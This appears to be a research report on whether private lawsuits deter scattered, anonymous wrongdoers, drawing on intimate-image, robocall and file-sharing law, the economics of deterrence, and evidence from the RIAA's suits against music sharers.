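# Do private lawsuits deter misuse by scattered, anonymous individuals?

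## Private lawsuits against people who are hard to identify

A private right of action lets an injured person sue the wrongdoer directly, without waiting for a regulator or prosecutor to act. American legislatures have often created one for wrongs that large numbers of people commit from behind a username, a false phone number or a home internet connection. It is unclear whether this deters them, because plaintiffs need someone to sue and many of these people are hard to find. The longest experience with such lawsuits comes from three areas of mostly American law: sexual images shared without consent, robocalls, and online copyright infringement.

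After Kara Jefts, an art historian at a Chicago university, ended a long relationship, her former boyfriend posted sexually explicit images from their Skype conversations on Facebook, along with violent threats. The images were also emailed to her friends and family and posted on websites that claim to expose people with sexually transmitted diseases. In *Protecting Does and Outing Mobsters*, the law scholar Elizabeth Brown (2018) uses the case to show how long the damage lasts, as searches for Jefts's name brought up mainly the abuse.

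A plaintiff named Noviello received 13 unwanted calls and texts from a business. A federal court in Texas awarded $500 for each, or $6,500 in total, according to the law firm Manatt's *One Call, One Damage Award, Holds Texas Federal Court*. In the third area, the victim is usually a company. Capstone Studios, which owns the film *Fall*, found 29 internet addresses that appeared to be sharing pirated copies of it. This led to *In re Subpoena of Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications* (2025), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

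A victim may sue to get money for what she lost, an order that makes the defendant stop, or a public finding that he wronged her. Legislators usually hope that private suits will also deter. General deterrence is the effect on people whom nobody has sued, and specific deterrence is the effect on the defendant himself. A suit can achieve one of these purposes without the others. Noviello won, for example, but other telemarketers may never have heard about it, and a suit that recovers no money could still frighten thousands of people. This report covers only deterrence, and a statute that fails to deter scattered, anonymous wrongdoers may still be worth having for the other reasons.

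In diffuse misuse, the kind at issue here, many people act separately, little is at stake in any single act, and those responsible hide their identities. File sharing is the best example. It usually runs on BitTorrent, which has no central server. Users' computers send each other pieces of a file, so thousands of people each contribute a little to the copying, and the network shows their IP addresses but not their names.

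Robocallers are a less clear example of scattered, anonymous individuals. People in the United States received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, legal and illegal together, or about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). One call does little harm. But there are far fewer callers than calls. In 2024 the Justice Department obtained an order against a single company for facilitating billions of robocalls. Many callers hide by "spoofing", or falsifying the number on the recipient's screen, and a significant share of the illegal traffic starts overseas.

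Intimate image abuse, the sharing or fabricating of sexual images of a person without consent, fits the pattern least. A woman can lose her job over one post. The first poster is often someone she knows, but strangers then copy and repost the image. In one survey that Brown cites, more than half of the people harassed online did not know who was responsible for the latest incident. A lawsuit that scares a teenager away from free music may not deter a vengeful former husband, so findings about one group should be applied to the other with caution.

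### What the statutes offer a plaintiff

All three regimes rely on statutory damages, a sum the law fixes for each violation, which the defendant owes without proof of actual loss. Legislators use them where a loss is real but hard to value in money, or too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

Congress created a federal claim for the disclosure of intimate images in March 2022, and it took effect on October 1 of that year. Under section 6851 of title 15, a person can sue anyone who disclosed an intimate image of her while knowing that she had not consented, or while recklessly disregarding whether she had. Agreeing to be photographed, or sending the picture to one person, does not count as consent to its circulation. She can recover her actual losses or a flat $150,000, plus legal fees, and the judge can order the defendant to stop displaying the image. In a case in the U.S. District Court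 for the Middle District of Alabama, a woman who accused the defendant of sharing her private video on Facebook disclaimed any actual damages and asked for the $150,000.

The claim excludes most commercial pornography, good-faith reports to the police, and disclosures on matters of public concern. It also covers only a person "whose body appears in whole or in part", a description that fits fabricated images poorly. The version of the DEFIANCE Act that the Senate passed would add digital forgeries.

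A judge who orders relief may protect the confidentiality of a plaintiff who uses a pseudonym, but the statutory section gives plaintiffs no automatic right to file under one. The Justice Department's guide for victims, *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent*, therefore advises them to consider asking the court for permission to sue as Jane Doe.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) lists New York, Pennsylvania and Washington among the states with their own civil claims. Minnesota's 2016 law, which Brown considered the most comprehensive at the time, allows damages, the defendant's profits, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 payable to the victim, and up to $1,000 a day from a defendant who ignores an injunction. Section 230 of the Communications Act generally bars private claims against an online service over material that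 somebody else posted, so a victim can usually sue only the poster.

The main law against robocalls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), in the U.S. Code under *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. It lets people sue over two kinds of calls. Someone called without consent by an autodialer or with an artificial or prerecorded voice can recover $500 per violation, or their actual loss if that is greater. Someone who gets more than one sales call from the same business within twelve months in violation of the do-not-call rules can recover up to $500 per call. A judge may triple either amount, to $1,500, if the caller acted willfully or knowingly.

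The prohibition on autodialed and prerecorded calls formally applies to callers abroad who ring people in the United States. Neither claim includes attorney's fees, so a case over a handful of calls is worth less than a lawyer's time. Even when the business is known, it matters whether the plaintiff can prove who did what. *Treble Trouble in Paradise* (2023), a post on the legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, explains that the judge refused to triple Noviello's award because no evidence linked the person who had promised to end the calls to the person who texted afterward.

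U.S. copyright law sets statutory damages per work infringed, however many times the work is shared. *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, the U.S. Copyright Office's edition of the relevant chapter of the statute, gives a range of $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 for willful infringement, and the minimum falls to $200 for someone who had no reason to know they were infringing. A person who shares one film with ten thousand strangers therefore owes a single award. A person who shares 30 separately released songs usually owes at least $22,500, and could owe $4.5 million if the infringement was willful.

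The same chapter contains the section 512 safe harbor, which protects intermediaries, the firms whose services wrongdoers use. Under its notice-and-takedown system, a host avoids damages for its users' infringement if it removes material promptly after a proper complaint, had no prior knowledge of the infringement, does not profit directly from infringement it could control, and has a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A user who thinks the complaint is mistaken can send a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury, that includes their name and address. The host then restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Most takedowns don't require anyone to identify the user, which explains much of their appeal.

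### How a John Doe suit proceeds

A plaintiff who needs the defendant's name files a John Doe suit, a lawsuit against an unknown person. The first step is to get a court's permission to subpoena records that may identify him. The complaint describes the defendant by whatever trace he left. Copyright owners have a good trace because BitTorrent's "trackers" will give anyone a list of the IP addresses sharing a given file. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. The victim of an image post usually has a username and a web page. The recipient of a robocall has a phone number that may belong to an uninvolved stranger, so she has to follow the call back through each carrier that passed it on.

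Some victims never sue because federal rules require plaintiffs to give their real names unless a judge agrees otherwise. Judges weigh the risk of retaliation against the public's interest in open courts, and embarrassment alone does not justify anonymity. In a case Brown describes, a client's security cameras filmed a Minnesota entertainer while she was changing costumes. The courts refused to let her sue as Jane Doe, in part because she had not brought her case under the state's image statute, which provides for confidential filings.

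After filing, the plaintiff needs early discovery. Parties normally exchange evidence only after they have met to plan the case, which is impossible when the defendant is unidentified, so she must ask the judge for an exception. Judges sometimes refuse. In 2018 a federal judge in Washington turned down Strike 3 Holdings, an adult-film company that files large numbers of near-identical suits, partly because shared connections, malware and disguised internet addresses can point to the wrong person, according to midpage's summary of *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Doe* (2018). The appeals court reversed the decision in 2020. Only the internet provider can link an address to a customer, according to Justia's summary of *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Doe* (2020), so Strike 3 could not deliver its complaint without a subpoena to the provider. In a 2025 case of the same name, the U.S. District Court for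 the District of Columbia granted the company's request.

Copyright owners once hoped to identify people without a lawsuit by using Section 512(h), which lets them obtain a subpoena from a court clerk rather than a judge. The Ninth Circuit held in Capstone's case that they cannot use it against a company that merely supplies an internet connection, because the subpoena depends on a takedown notice and such a company has nothing to take down. Two other appeals courts had already ruled the same way. Copyright owners can still use these subpoenas against companies that host content.

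When the defendant's act was speech, the Constitution adds another test. The First Amendment protects anonymous speakers, so a plaintiff who wants the name behind a post generally has to show more than a well-drafted complaint. Other courts borrow their tests from two state decisions. In one of them, *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court refused to let a software company identify a critic on a Yahoo message board. It held that such a plaintiff must try to notify the poster and allow time to object, specify the exact statements, and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's interest in anonymity.

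The Delaware Supreme Court shortened that list in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), where a town councilman sought to identify an anonymous online commenter. It kept the notice and evidence requirements, requiring enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, and dropped the separate weighing. It also excused the councilman from proving what he could not know without the commenter's identity, such as the commenter's state of mind.

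A victim whose intimate images are posted online can swear that she is the person pictured and that she never agreed to their release, but until she learns who the poster is, she can rarely prove what he knew. *Cahill* excuses plaintiffs from proving such things at this stage, so under it she would probably learn his name. *Dendrite* leaves a judge more room to refuse. Brown thought the hurdles too high for these victims, and found in 2018 that only Virginia had a statutory standard for identifying anonymous posters. Courts have protected file sharers' anonymity much less, reasoning that copying a film expresses little.

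Once she has permission, the victim of a post subpoenas the platform for the account's details and the IP addresses used to log in to it. Many platforms never learned the user's real name. Others resist the subpoena, and a website run from abroad with no American office can usually ignore it. If the victim does get an address, she subpoenas the internet provider that assigned it. Providers can often match an address to a customer, as the digital-rights group EFF notes, but they also reassign addresses, so she needs the exact time of the login and a provider that still has the log for it. No general federal law requires American providers to keep such logs for a fixed period. If the user connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through its own servers, the address belongs to the VPN company, which may keep no logs at all.

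Delay makes the log problem worse. In June 2025, a federal magistrate judge in *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* gave the subscriber 30 days to object and the internet provider 10 more to hand over the name, and ordered the provider to preserve the records meanwhile. That order protects only records that still exist when the subpoena arrives. A copyright owner starts with an IP address and needs only one subpoena, but the victim of an anonymous post must first subpoena the website for the address, and the provider may delete its log in the meantime.

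A subpoena to an internet provider yields the name of whoever pays the bill. Cox, the provider in Capstone's case, notified the 29 subscribers Capstone wanted to identify. Twenty-eight raised no objection, so Cox gave Capstone their identities. The other wrote to the court that he had not downloaded *Fall* and had just realized that his Wi-Fi had no password. A magistrate judge noticed that the whole subpoena was invalid only after this letter, when Capstone already had the 28 names.

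The plaintiff then amends her complaint and has the papers delivered to the person she now believes responsible. He may fight the suit, settle, or ignore it, in which case the court can enter a default judgment in her favor. If she wins, she must still collect the money. A defendant with too few reachable assets is judgment-proof, and a former boyfriend on a modest salary is unlikely to produce $150,000. The federal government has the same problem. The order against the company behind those billions of robocalls carried a $10 million penalty, which the company did not have to pay because it could not afford to.

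A plaintiff with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of five such hurdles would clear them all about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative, and the real ones surely differ a lot between a careless file sharer and an overseas call center. In theory, a large enough award can deter people even if they have only a small chance of having to pay it.

### What would count as evidence of deterrence

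Lawsuits deter misuse if there is less misuse than there would have been without them. Nobody can observe how much there would have been, so every study of deterrence has to estimate it. Counts of suits filed, dollars awarded or images removed do not help much, because they measure legal activity and could be the same whether the suits deter a lot of misuse or none.

A drop in wrongdoing after a wave of suits is better evidence, but it is weak by itself because something else may have changed in the same months. According to the 2026 Congressional Research Service report, the number of robocalls often falls when the authorities stop a major scam or carriers introduce a new countermeasure, then rebounds as callers find a way around it. Anyone who looked only at the first few months after a big judgment could easily credit the judgment with a temporary fall that had another cause. It helps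 to compare a state that creates a civil claim with a similar state that does not, or file sharers who could face a suit with others who could not. If misuse falls equally in both groups, the suits probably had little to do with it.

Even a good comparison depends on what the researcher can observe. A file sharer who starts using a VPN after reading about lawsuits disappears from the lists of IP addresses in his country and looks deterred, even though he shares as much as before. With intimate images, researchers can make the opposite error and miss a real drop in offenses. Many victims don't complain because they fear retaliation, so a law that makes complaining safer could increase complaints while offenses fall.

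## What economic theory predicts about suing anonymous wrongdoers

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, worked out why a large penalty might make up for a small chance of having to pay it. He dispensed with theories that trace crime to psychological defects or inherited traits, and assumed that offenders choose as other people do. A person commits an offense if he expects more satisfaction from it than from spending his time some other way. Economists call that satisfaction utility, and for an offense the expected utility is

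EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the money value of everything the offender gains from the offense, including pleasure. The term f is the sanction, also in money, p is the chance that he suffers it, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, the formula reduces to Y − pf, where pf is the expected sanction. If he has nothing better to do with his time, he offends whenever Y is larger than pf. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 deters him as much as a certain loss of $100.

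Raising p, the chance that an offender is caught, is expensive because it takes police officers, judges and juries. Raising a fine costs the public almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Legislators rely on something like this reasoning when they offer victims $150,000 for one disclosed image and expect that sum to deter posters whom victims seldom find.

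### A worked example

In a private suit the victim does the work of the police. She has to find out about the wrong, decide to sue, identify the wrongdoer, win, and then collect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, breaks down the risk of criminal punishment in the same way, into the chance of arrest, the chance of prosecution after an arrest, and so on. For a lawsuit the formula becomes

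expected sanction = P(finds out) × P(sues) × P(identifies) × P(wins) × the smaller of the award and what he can lose

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The last term covers collection.

Suppose a man posts an intimate image under a false name, and the statute sets damages at $150,000. In this hypothetical case, half of such victims discover the post, 5 percent of those sue, 40 percent of those who sue learn the poster's name, and 90 percent of those who learn it win. His chance of a judgment against him is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent. If he could pay in full, the expected sanction would be $1,350. But he has only $10,000 that a court could take, so the expected sanction is $90.

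If Congress raised the award to $250,000, his expected loss would still be $90, because he has only $10,000 to lose. If victims identified posters twice as often, it would be $180. The table also includes two cases in which the victim knows from the start who did it.

| Invented case | Chance of a judgment | Most he can lose | Expected sanction | Victim's expected recovery when she files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
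| Anonymous poster, $150,000 award | 0.9% | $10,000 | $90 | $3,600 |
| Anonymous poster, $250,000 award | 0.9% | $10,000 | $90 | $3,600 |
| Anonymous poster, identification twice as likely | 1.8% | $10,000 | $180 | $7,200 |
| Known poster, $150,000 award | 2.25% | $10,000 | $225 | $9,000 |
| Known poster who can pay the $150,000 | 2.25% | $150,000 | $3,375 | $135,000 |

An expected sanction of $90 should deter only people who value the act at less than $90. It should stop a stranger who would get $5 worth of amusement from reposting the image, but not an enraged man who might have paid $1,000 to humiliate his former partner. This is a reason to expect more deterrence from suits against casual file sharers, whose gains are small, than from suits against vengeful exes.

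That advantage shrinks for people who share a lot. Copyright awards grow with each work infringed, but a sharer can lose no more than he owns. Once an award would take all of it, the only added deterrent to sharing another film is a slightly higher chance of getting caught.

People can also avoid lawsuits by hiding. Suppose a VPN costs $60 a year and makes identification practically impossible. A file sharer who faces an expected sanction of $500 a year will buy the VPN and keep sharing, unless the free films are worth less than $60 a year to him. Once the expected sanction exceeds $60, larger awards don't deter anyone else. The price of effective concealment therefore limits deterrence, much as the defendant's savings do.

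### Defendants who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis of that second ceiling. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000. In Shavell's model, people can lower the chance of an accident by taking care, at some cost to themselves. If they must pay for any harm they cause, those with very little money take no care, and the others take more care the more they have to lose.

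The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a person who took proper care owes nothing, so he can have enough reason to take care even when his assets are smaller than the harm he might do. Liability for posting an image has the same feature, since anyone can avoid it by not posting. The law can therefore deter a poster who has less than $150,000, as long as his assets multiplied by the chance of a judgment exceed what the post is worth to him. If that chance is 0.9 percent, someone who values the post at $200 would need more than about $22,000 in assets to be deterred.

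Economists long used "judgment-proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them and reserving the second term for wrongdoers nobody catches. A larger award can make up for defendants who disappear, provided that those who are caught can pay. If victims catch one wrongdoer in ten, an award of ten times the harm restores the full incentive to avoid causing it. With a 0.9 percent chance of a judgment, the award would have to be about 111 times the harm, which few individuals could pay. An anonymous poster with modest savings is hard to catch and can't pay an award large enough to make up for that.

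Shavell considers the possible remedies. Compulsory liability insurance suits drivers, but it is hard to imagine requiring it of everyone with a phone, and courts may refuse to enforce a policy that covers conduct contrary to public policy. Requiring people to have a minimum level of assets before going online is no more practical. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is expensive for the public. The remaining options are direct regulation and extending liability to someone who has money and some control over the wrongdoer.

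### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, raising either the likelihood or the size of a sanction by 10 percent increases the expected sanction equally. People indifferent to risk respond to both changes alike, while cautious people respond more to size and people who enjoy risk respond more to likelihood. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought likelihood mattered more, and that early estimates for seven felonies in the United States were mostly consistent with that view. He inferred that offenders, on balance, like risk.

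Nagin, reviewing later and better studies, also finds that certainty deters more than severity. The five studies of imprisonment he considers most convincing had very different results. In a randomized trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay. California threatened people convicted of a third serious felony with 25 years or more, and arrests among people with two such convictions were about 20 percent lower than among similar people with one. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age when adult courts take over found no convincing sign that the harsher penalties deterred them.

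The evidence for policing looks better. In one experiment, police doubled their patrols, on average, at places with a lot of crime, and total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin's conclusion is narrower than the usual claim that certainty of punishment deters crime, because nearly all the favorable evidence concerns the chance of being caught, and very little concerns the chance of conviction or prison afterward.

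Nagin also thinks that punishment has diminishing returns, so the first few weeks in jail deter more than the tenth year. If that holds for money, going from no liability to a real risk of losing $10,000 could deter a good deal, while raising liability from $150,000 to $250,000 would add little deterrence, even for someone who could pay.

I would be wary of carrying the finding about certainty straight over to lawsuits.

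Police deter crime mainly by being visibly present, which stops offenses before they start. Nagin found little strong evidence that catching offenders afterward deters others. A plaintiff can use a subpoena only after the offense, often months later, and that delay may also weaken deterrence. In a review of research on how people perceive the risk of punishment, Tyler (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last.

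### Whether anyone will sue

The example assumed that one victim in twenty who finds out will sue. If money were the only motive, none would. A victim who files has a 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 percent chance of a judgment worth $10,000, so she can expect $3,600. If the case costs her $20,000 in legal fees, she loses $16,400 on average. She would break even only if the poster could pay about $56,000, and when she files she doesn't know who he is or what he owns. Victims who sue anyway may want an order to take the image down or a public finding, or may have a lawyer who works for free. If these victims didn't sue, the expected sanction would fall from $90 to zero.

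A lawsuit can benefit society even when it would cost the plaintiff more than she expects to recover. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive to Use...*, argues that litigants ignore both the legal costs they impose on other people, which leads to too many suits, and the deterrent effect of suing, which leads to too few. Suppose that a suit would cost the victim $20,000, and that news of it would prevent five other postings, each doing $10,000 of harm. Society would gain, but she still wouldn't file. Conversely, a company that can extract settlements cheaply has reason to keep suing even if its suits deter nobody else.

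One way to get more enforcement is to pay for it. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private firms investigate and prosecute offenders and keep the fines, with the firm paying the defendant's legal expenses if it lost. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that such firms would enforce too much. When offenders are hard to catch, a sensible legislature sets the fine well above the harm to save on catching them, but the high fine would lead private firms to spend more on catching them. Landes and Posner were comparing private firms with an ideal public agency, and they added that real agencies might do worse.

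Their analysis also suggests leaving a wrong to private suits when the victim knows who is responsible and that person can pay. Victims of car accidents and broken contracts usually know whom to sue. Burglary victims usually don't, and burglars tend to have no money, so in practice burglary is left to the police. Anonymous abuse online looks more like burglary on both counts. Copyright infringement on BitTorrent falls in between, because the plaintiff can get a lead on every sharer from the network.

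An enforcer paid by the case also profits from accusing innocent people. Landes and Posner thought that framing someone would usually be a poor investment, because true claims are easier to prove. Their argument is weaker when the evidence is an IP address. Someone whose neighbor used his Wi-Fi may pay a $3,000 settlement rather than spend $20,000 on a defense. Such mistakes are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If innocent subscribers run nearly the same risk as guilty ones, a person gains little safety by obeying the law.

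### Making suits pay

Statutory damages increase what a plaintiff can recover for a small loss. Fee-shifting helps with the cost of suing by making a losing defendant pay the winner's lawyer. Suppose a known business causes someone $3,000 of harm, she has a 90 percent chance of winning, and the case costs $20,000. Without fee-shifting, she can expect to recover $2,700, so she doesn't sue. With it, she can expect 90 percent of $23,000, or $20,700, which is slightly more than the case costs.

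Fee-shifting helps much less against an anonymous defendant, because only winners recover their fees. If the plaintiff has a 40 percent chance of identifying him, her expected recovery in the same case drops to $8,280, and she pays for any failed search herself. Fee-shifting adds nothing against the poster with $10,000, since her lawyer's bill and her damages would come out of the same $10,000.

Class actions deal with wrongs that do a little harm to each of many people. Landes and Posner describe them as a way of moving the claim from the victims, none of whom has enough at stake to sue, to a lawyer who does. For example, a robocaller might make a million illegal calls at a profit of one cent each, or $10,000 in all, and run a 2 percent risk of a class judgment at $500 a call. The judgment would be $500 million, which almost no caller could pay. A business with $20 million in assets would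 therefore face an expected loss of $400,000 and have reason to stop calling, while a shell company with $50,000 would expect to lose only $1,000 and would still profit from the calls.

So these devices work best against businesses that have assets, commit the same violation many times, and want to keep trading under the same name. A class action also needs many victims of the same defendant. In file sharing, one copyright owner faces many defendants, but can at least reuse the same complaint. A woman whose image a stranger posted usually has no fellow plaintiffs and no second case to spread her costs over.

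### Holding intermediaries liable

When a wrongdoer is hidden or broke, the law can instead hold liable a firm whose services he needs. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term gatekeeper liability for holding private parties liable when they can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Accountants and lawyers, for example, can be held liable when their clients commit fraud. A web host, a phone carrier or a payment company can be in a similar position. Shavell adds that for shifting liability to reduce risk, the third party must have assets of its own at stake and be able to control what the wrongdoer does.

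A large host meets the first condition easily. If the law made it liable as though it had posted the image itself, its expected sanction would be $3,375 per image, as in the last row of the table. Victims would also have much more reason to sue, since each could expect to recover $135,000 and spend $20,000. If half of those who found out sued, the expected sanction would rise to $33,750. The host can also prevent the harm by refusing an upload, as a carrier can refuse a call. Refusing an upload does not in itself deter the person who tried it, though repeated failures may eventually discourage him.

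The main drawback of making the host liable is that it will remove lawful material. When a complaint arrives, the host often cannot tell whether the person in the picture consented. Let q be the chance that the post is unlawful, L the host's liability if it leaves an unlawful post up, and m what the host earns from the post. The host does best by removing the post whenever q × L is greater than m. If the post earns $1 and the liability is $10,000, it should remove anything with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being unlawful. This calculation leaves out the value of a lawful post to its author and readers. Anyone who wants a lawful post taken down can exploit this by complaining about it.

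Lawmakers can reduce over-removal by penalizing false complaints or by letting the author object. But if objecting means signing a copyright counter-notice, an anonymous critic must give up either the post or their anonymity. Over-removal should matter less where the gatekeeper has better evidence. For example, a carrier that sees one customer place a million very short calls in a day has better grounds for suspicion than a host looking at a single photograph.

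Gatekeepers also help only if wrongdoers can't easily go around them. A poster turned away by a large American platform may find a foreign site that ignores American courts, and a robocaller dropped by one carrier will look for another.

### Deterrence beyond the arithmetic

Defenders of private suits can object that people act on the probability of a sanction as they perceive it, since almost nobody knows the true one, and that a few well-reported cases can change that perception. If an anonymous poster thinks he has a 10 percent chance of losing $10,000, he will behave as if he faced a certain loss of $1,000. One well-chosen case that gets into the newspapers might therefore deter more people than a hundred quiet settlements.

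Survey research gives this argument some support. According to Nagin, people who think punishment is more certain report less offending, or less intention to offend. But one study of young people found that they expected a risk of jail for car theft that was 5.2 percentage points higher on average once they reached adulthood, with no convincing effect on the crimes they reported. People can also underestimate their risk. Someone posting under a false name may put it at zero, and someone who expected to be sued but wasn't may lower his estimate.

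Lawsuits can also hurt defendants beyond the award. Nagin suggests that the disapproval of friends and family, and the loss of social and economic standing, may hurt offenders far more than the official penalty. He thinks this harm depends more on getting caught than on the sentence, which would help explain why the certainty of being caught matters so much.

Stigma can deter even judgment-proof defendants, because a man with no savings can still lose his job and his friends. Suppose the anonymous poster would pay $50,000 to avoid exposure. His chance of exposure is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 1 percent, so stigma adds $500 to the $90. That is a large improvement, but the same probabilities still reduce the $50,000 to a hundredth of its value. Stigma should be strongest for an ex-partner whom the victim can name at once, and weakest for a stranger in another country. It also depends on other people's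 disapproval, and a student's friends may see nothing wrong with free music.

Finally, a statute can change what people consider acceptable. Some will stop sharing a friend's private pictures because it is now against the law, without estimating their chances in court. I find this plausible, but it supports having a law more than it supports private suits, since a criminal statute or a school campaign could have the same effect.

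### Predictions to test

If the arithmetic is roughly right, the evidence from file sharing, robocalls and intimate images should show several patterns:

- Raising the award should have little effect on individuals with few assets, while making them easier to identify should have more.
- Suits should cluster where defendants are cheap to find and can pay at least a settlement. Victims of a single anonymous poster should rarely sue, however large the statutory sum.
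- Private suits should push established businesses toward compliance and leave fraudulent callers and short-lived companies mostly unaffected.
- A well-publicized wave of suits should reduce casual misuse quickly. The effect should fade as the news does, and some of the apparent decline should turn out to be people hiding better.
- Pressure on intermediaries should reduce the volume of misuse more than suits against individuals do, at the price of more mistaken removals, and some of the misuse should move to firms that the courts can't reach.

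If lawsuits deter mainly through stigma, they should deter people whose friends and employers would hear about the suit, even when the plaintiff collects nothing. If the law deters mainly by changing norms, behavior should change when the law passes and people learn of it, whether or not anyone sues.

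## Before-and-after studies of lawsuits against music file sharers

The closest thing to an experiment on mass lawsuits against anonymous people is a campaign that American record companies began in 2003, when they started suing thousands of people for sharing songs. Academics and market research firms were already measuring file sharing at the time. Sweden and France later passed laws that threatened file sharers while neighboring countries did not, which allows a better comparison.

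### The record industry's campaign

Record companies had first sued the makers of file-sharing software, starting with Napster in December 1999, but users moved to a new network each time a court closed an old one. In late June 2003 the companies' trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), announced that it would sue users. It targeted people who offered songs to others, because they were easy to find. Its investigators used the same file-sharing software, searched for songs that RIAA's members owned, and recorded the IP addresses they were offered from.

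The RIAA announced its first 261 lawsuits on September 8, 2003. One defendant, a 12-year-old girl in New York public housing, had to apologize publicly and pay $2,000, according to *RIAA v. The People* (2008), a detailed history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the campaign. The RIAA also offered amnesty to anyone who came forward, deleted their downloads and promised to stop. Only 1,108 people signed, perhaps because the fine print still let the record companies sue them.

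RIAA had obtained the names through section 512(h) subpoenas. A federal appeals court ended that practice on December 19, 2003, so RIAA switched to John Doe suits and announced 532 of them on January 21, 2004. By February 2006 it had sued 17,587 people, and it then stopped publishing a running total. A year later it began sending letters to college students through their universities, offering to settle for about $3,000 before it sued.

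By 2008 the companies had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, most of whom settled for between $3,000 and $11,000. Jammie Thomas, a mother of two in Minnesota, went to trial, and the jury ordered her to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. The judge later threw out the verdict over a faulty jury instruction. The RIAA also made mistakes, accusing a grandmother of downloading rap with a program that did not run on her computer and suing a woman who had been dead for months.

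The mass filings stopped in the fall of 2008, after about 35,000 people had been sued, according to *Music Industry to Abandon Mass Suits* (McBride and Smith, 2008). The RIAA planned instead to have internet providers warn their customers, without asking the providers for the customers' names. Its chairman, Mitch Bainwol, said the suits had taught the public that file sharing was illegal.

The expected financial penalty for file sharing was tiny. More than 20 million Americans still used file-sharing software six months after the suits began. If the RIAA pursued 7,000 of them a year, each had about a 0.035 percent chance of being pursued that year. At $3,000 to $11,000 per settlement, the expected penalty was roughly $1 to $4 a year. People who offered large collections ran a higher risk. The suits could deter everyone else only if they overestimated the danger, feared something besides the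 settlement payment, or had little reason to share in the first place.

### What the counts showed

*File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* (Naraine, 2003) reported Nielsen data showing that traffic on Kazaa, the most popular network, fell 15 percent between the June announcement and the week ending July 6. That week included the Fourth of July holiday, when people may have been away from their computers.

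CNN/Money's *Music sharing slows* (2003) attributed a much larger fall to the threats. According to the market research firm NPD, 14.5 million households acquired music files in April 2003, 12.7 million in May and 10.4 million in June. But the RIAA made its announcement in the last week of June, so the announcement cannot explain the drop in May and can explain very little of the drop in June. In April, record companies sued four students for running song search engines on campus networks, which may have scared some people. The end of the college year may also have mattered.

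Comparing the same month in two years avoids the seasonal problem. The research firm comScore, which tracks a panel of consumers, found that fewer people ran each of the four file-sharing programs it sampled in November 2003 than in November 2002. The Pew Research Center reported the declines as 15 percent for Kazaa, 25 percent for WinMX, 9 percent for BearShare and 59 percent for Grokster. So users did not just switch among those four programs, though they may have moved to newer networks such as eDonkey.

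Any drop in file sharing that the lawsuits caused in 2003 did not last. The monitoring company BigChampagne, whose figures the record labels used, found that traffic on file-sharing networks doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. *Lesson Spurned?*, an analysis of Pew's surveys, also found a "sharp decline" in 2003 followed by steady growth.

The RIAA responded that piracy would have been worse without the lawsuits. McBride and Smith reported that the share of internet users who downloaded music had stayed at around 19 percent for several years, although the number of files kept growing. Internet connections were also getting faster, which would have increased file sharing with or without lawsuits.

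### Kazaa users before and after the threats

Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, tracked individual users instead of totals. Their program repeatedly recorded which files people were offering on Kazaa. It never contacted anyone, so it gave users no reason to change their behavior. The sample was 2,056 of the 6,000 most active users. Tracking began in the week of March 3, 2003, more than three months before the RIAA's announcement in June, and ended a year later. It therefore also covered the 261 suits in September, the appeals court's ruling in December and the John Doe suits in January.

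Over that year, most of the heavy sharers offered fewer files, typically cutting the number by more than 90 percent. Most of the lighter sharers also cut back, typically to a third of their original level. Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a substantial amount of music remained available.

The December ruling is the most useful of the four events because it reduced the threat. RIAA lost its cheapest way of identifying people, but the damages it could claim stayed the same. The number of files offered gradually rose again, and those still on Kazaa used it more often. This would be expected if the risk of being identified matters more than the size of the award. The evidence is weak, though, because the John Doe suits began only about a month later, and that month included the Christmas holidays.

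A 90 percent cut in sharing seems large for an expected sanction of a few dollars. Klumpp (2012), in *File Sharing, Network Architecture, and Copyright Enforcement*, explains it with a simple game. Suppose a downloaded song is worth V to a user, offering songs to others earns him nothing, and r is the expected cost of being sued for offering them. He gets V − r if he downloads and shares, but V if he downloads with sharing switched off, so he does better by not sharing, however small r is. To deter him from downloading, the record companies would have had to file far more suits, enough to raise r above V.

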